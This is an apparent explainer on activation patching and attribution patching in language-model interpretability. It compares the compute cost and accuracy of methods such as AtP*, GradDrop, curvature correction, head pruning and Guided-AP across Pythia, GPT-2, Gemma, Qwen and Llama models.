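Another advantage of random subsets is that each run can use a different prompt pair. The number of runs therefore does not have to grow in proportion to the number of pairs, whereas with both kinds of blocks it does. All three methods lose most of the exact savings, because a group scattered over the whole model leaves few layers or positions whose computation can be reused.

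Ordinary patching can also take fewer runs when there are multiple pairs. In a simplified version of another method that Kramár and colleagues tested, the researcher patches each node on one randomly chosen pair, then tests only the 1 percent with the largest effects on the remaining pairs. With 100 pairs and 34.4 million nodes, this takes about 68 million runs instead of 3.4 billion. It can easily miss a node like the one that responds only to "Jessica", which the first step would overlook five times out of six.

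### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates each node's effect separately without patching anything. It uses the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. A backward pass, the procedure developers use to train models, calculates this rate for every activation at once. For noising, the estimate is:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient on the clean run

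If a neuron's value is 0.2 on the clean prompt and 1.2 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.3, the estimated effect is (1.2 − 0.2) × −0.3 = −0.3. For a vector, such as a head output, the researcher multiplies each component's difference by its gradient and adds the results. For denoising, the researcher subtracts the corrupted value from the clean value and uses the gradient from the corrupted run.

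Each prompt pair needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many nodes there are. For the neurons of Llama 3.1 70B on one short pair, this takes 0.02 seconds of GPU time instead of 50 hours.

Nanda estimates that the method is 30,000 times as fast as patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt. This figure is the 120,000 forward passes of that sweep divided by four. Nanda calls this kind of comparison "somewhat unfair" because a researcher could search from coarse to fine instead. Compared with the earlier coarse-to-fine example of 3,200 runs, the method is 800 times as fast.

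The same three passes also provide the vectors needed to estimate every edge, but the number of passes then understates the total computation, because the researcher also has to multiply two vectors for each edge at each position. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia-2.8B these multiplications take more computation than obtaining the vectors, even with each MLP treated as a single node.

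The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly with the patch. Nanda found it decent for small activations, such as head outputs, and bad for whole residual stream vectors. Normalisation may be part of the reason, because the model rescales the stream by its size before passing it to each component. Nanda recommends treating that size as a constant in the backward pass. In a simplified calculation, Kramár and colleagues find that this improves the estimate when the clean and corrupted vectors point in very different directions, but mostly worsens it when a patch changes the stream only slightly, as a neuron patch does.

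### Important nodes that gradients miss

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching can estimate an important node's effect as near zero when attention is saturated. A head converts its attention scores into weights that add up to 1. When one token receives almost all the attention, a small change in its score barely changes its weight, so the gradient is close to zero. But a patch can change the score by much more, enough to change the weight.

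Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.9997, and patching its key lowers its score by 10. The weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88, but the gradient predicts a change of −0.003, which is more than 250 times too small.

The fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. For queries, the researcher combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys. Keys are harder because each one affects the attention of every later position, but changing one key scales all the other weights by the same factor, which allows a shortcut. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

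The gradient estimate can also miss a node whose effects along different routes largely cancel. Suppose a node directly raises the metric by 1.00 but lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10 percent, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In a 36-layer model, GradDrop would raise the estimate in the example from 0.01 to about 0.04, which is still too low but moves the node up the ranking.

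Of the three neurons whose estimates GradDrop most clearly improved, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its estimate must have been wrong for a different reason, such as cancellation between two indirect routes.

GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. With that reuse, the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B require 40.5 backward passes, equivalent to 81 forward passes. Attribution patching with both fixes, which Kramár and colleagues call AtP*, takes the equivalent of at most 87 forward passes per pair instead of 4. On the short prompt, this is less than half a second of GPU time.

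### The tests on Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues compared these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested neurons separately from the four attention sites of each head, and counted each neuron or site at each token position as its own node. In Pythia-12B, the city prompt has 5.2 million neuron nodes, and a 15-token pair from the name task has 86,400 attention nodes. They also used the 120 name pairs, the 100 "a" or "an" pairs, and a pair of unrelated text fragments.

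They measured how many forward passes each method needs to find and verify the nodes with the largest true effects. The count includes the passes for the initial estimates and for patching nodes in order of estimated effect until the researcher reaches the last of the true top nodes. A perfect ranking would find the top 100 nodes in 100 passes. A single badly underrated node can make the count very large.

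Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than any method based on groups, and those methods needed fewer than patching nodes one by one in random order. The two fixes improved the results further. For attention nodes, most of the gain came from recalculating the attention weights. GradDrop recovered some important neurons on single prompt pairs but helped less on larger sets, because cancellation often depends on the prompt. AtP* did much better when the goal was to find only 90 percent of the top nodes, which shows that it missed few nodes.

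The unrelated text fragments made attribution patching only somewhat less effective, so it does not seem to need carefully matched prompts. Denoising was a bigger problem, since AtP* was notably worse at ranking nodes for denoising than for noising on the 120 name pairs. Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this difference.

The AtP* paper recommends AtP* for a single prompt pair. For a larger set of pairs, it suggests attribution patching with only the attention fix for attention nodes, and plain attribution patching for neurons. Ordinary patching may be better for whole layers, which are few and respond less linearly. If a layer sweep still takes too many runs because the prompt is long, the paper suggests patching nodes together, in blocks for one pair and in random subsets for many.

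### Pruning heads before the search

Andersen and colleagues used pruning, a technique for shrinking models by removing unimportant parts, to discard heads before path patching. They tested this approach on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Andersen and colleagues score each head in two ways. One score combines the size of the head's weights with its activations on the clean prompts. The other uses the difference between its activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, which gives higher scores to heads that respond to the detail that changes the answer. For each score, they remove the lowest-ranked heads, choosing a cut-off just before the model's performance drops sharply. They then run path patching only on the heads that remain after at least one of the two prunings.

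Computing the scores requires only unpatched runs on 200 prompts per task, but finding the cut-offs requires further runs. Removing an average of 56 percent of the heads reduces computation by 59.63 to 93.27 percent.

It also misses many of the heads that full path patching finds. The share it recovered, averaged over the four models, ranged from 52 percent on a task about gendered pronouns to 78 percent on the task of completing a sentence with a later year. The lowest share for a single model was 34 percent, for GPT-2 large on the pronoun task. Path patching cannot recover a head that pruning has removed. Andersen and colleagues did not include MLPs in the search.

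The reduced search can miss heads without restoring less of the logit difference. For pronouns in GPT-2 large, it found 23 heads that restored 80 percent of the difference, while the full search found 73 heads that restored 74 percent. But on the name task in the same model, it found 92 heads instead of 193, and the restored share fell from 93 to 68 percent.

### Correcting the estimates with curvature

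Two papers from 2026 try to make attribution patching more accurate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for curvature, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. For a single number, the formula is:

effect ≈ gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

For a vector, the curvature is a large matrix, but a second backward pass can multiply it by the change without constructing it. If the change is large, the researcher can divide it into several steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature terms at each one. Doubling the number of steps cuts the remaining error to roughly a quarter.

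Zhang and Wang find that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting neuron estimates with the component's curvature alone made them worse.

They tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects across all heads.

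| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for names in most models but removes little of the error for facts. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 ranks 7th by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

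Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. They suggest correcting only the components with high scores, and report that this achieved 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation on the name task in GPT-2 small. However, the score contains the same curvature term as the one-step correction, so calculating it for every component already requires most of the computation for that correction. The saving is more convincing when the researcher uses the score to decide which components need several steps.

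It is also unclear whether the correction saves computation compared with exact patching. In their comparisons, Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head, but patching that head exactly takes only one forward pass. They write elsewhere that two backward passes can correct all heads on a prompt together. This shared calculation takes much less computation, but it mixes interactions between heads into the results.

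The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models. Exact patching of all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 short prompts takes about two minutes of arithmetic, so it could be faster than the correction even with large software overheads.

### Correcting the estimates with a few exact runs

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues, including both researchers who wrote the curvature paper, took a different approach with Guided-AP. It measures the errors of attribution patching on a small sample, using exact patching, and uses them to correct the remaining estimates. This works because the errors on a given prompt often have the same sign.

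For each layer, the method makes 256 exact runs:

1. Rank the neurons by estimated effect, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch 64 neurons drawn evenly from the groups.
2. Calculate the median error of the 64 estimates.
3. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimated effects.
4. Add the median error to the estimates of all neurons that remain unpatched.

Zhang and colleagues tested three layers each of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which have 14,336 to 25,600 neurons per layer. Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent on Gemma, 11 to 24 percent on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 percent on Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same running time on exact runs for the largest estimates.

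The correction needs a representative sample. When the median error was calculated from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings.

The next table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. The error is the sum of the absolute errors as a percentage of the sum of the absolute effects. The times are for one layer on one prompt.

| Method | Names, error | Names, seconds | Facts, error | Facts, seconds |
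|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Plus exact runs for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| AtP* plus 256 exact runs | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 |
| Curvature correction for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exhaustive patching | 0% | 125 | 0% | 53 |

The curvature correction took about seven times as long as Guided-AP on names and was less accurate. In a separate measurement on attention heads, Zhang and colleagues found that one curvature calculation took about as long as 15 exact runs.

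Guided-AP mainly improves the estimated sizes of the effects. Checking the largest estimates already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction adds little for a researcher who only wants to find those neurons. The speed advantage also depends on the accuracy required. Guided-AP was 7.9 times as fast as checking the largest estimates at bringing the error on Gemma below 1 percent on names. For matching verbs to their subjects, 32 exact runs were enough, and Guided-AP was slower. On facts, Guided-AP did not get the error below 1 percent.

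Using 256 runs in each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B would total 20,480 patched runs per prompt pair. That is 112 times fewer than patching each of its 2.3 million neurons, and the runs would take under two minutes of GPU time on the short prompt.

The method can also use errors measured on earlier prompts to correct later estimates, because the same component often has a similar error throughout a task. Zhang and colleagues measured the exact effects of heads 1,600 times across 50 prompts and used the errors to correct estimates of average effects on 100 new prompts. In Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, 1,600 measurements are 3 percent of a full sweep over the 50 prompts.

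On factual prompts, the correction reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent in the two models they tested. On the name task in Qwen 2.5 7B, the error rose by 52 percent, probably because they had measured only heads with large estimates, which were not representative. Where the correction helps, they project that it saves as much computation as it uses after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a typical study with 100 pairs, checking more of the largest estimates is a better use of the computation.

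### Checking only the top 1,000 candidates

Ranking all nodes by attribution patching and then checking the top 1,000 takes two unpatched forward passes, one backward pass and 1,000 patched runs per prompt pair. These counts do not depend on the size of the model or the length of the prompt, although the compute per run does. For several pairs, a researcher can first average the estimates across pairs and then patch the same 1,000 nodes on every pair, which takes 100,000 patched runs for 100 pairs.

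The table compares the GPU time with that of exhaustive neuron sweeps on 1,024-token prompts, using full runs in both cases.

| Model | Exhaustive, 1 pair | Top 1,000, 1 pair | Exhaustive, 100 pairs | Top 1,000, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6.7 h | 0.6 s | 666 h | 1.1 min |
| GPT-2 XL | 698 h | 8 s | 69,800 h | 13 min |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,340 h | 41 s | 534,000 h | 1.1 h |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 234,000 h | 6 min | 23.4 million h | 10 h |

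At $3 per GPU-hour, the largest of these checks costs about $30 instead of $70 million. On the short prompt, checking the top 1,000 neuron nodes of Llama 3.1 70B takes about 5 seconds for one pair and 9 minutes for 100 pairs.

A list of 1,000 nodes is long enough to absorb moderate ranking errors, such as a node that belongs in 7th place but appears in 27th. It offers less protection against saturated attention, which can make an estimate hundreds of times too small. Patching a random sample of the unlisted nodes would reveal little about such misses. If 1,000 randomly chosen nodes were all unimportant, the researcher could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of the unlisted nodes are important. On the short prompt, that could still be about 100,000 neuron nodes.

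Patching random subsets of nodes is a stronger test, because each run covers many nodes. Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 nodes that AtP* ranked highest, patched random subsets of the rest, and calculated from the results an upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed. The limit assumes that effects are roughly additive, and it tightens with more runs. Even with 5,000 runs for this test, one short pair on Llama 3.1 70B needs only about 6,000 patched runs in total, or half a minute of GPU time.
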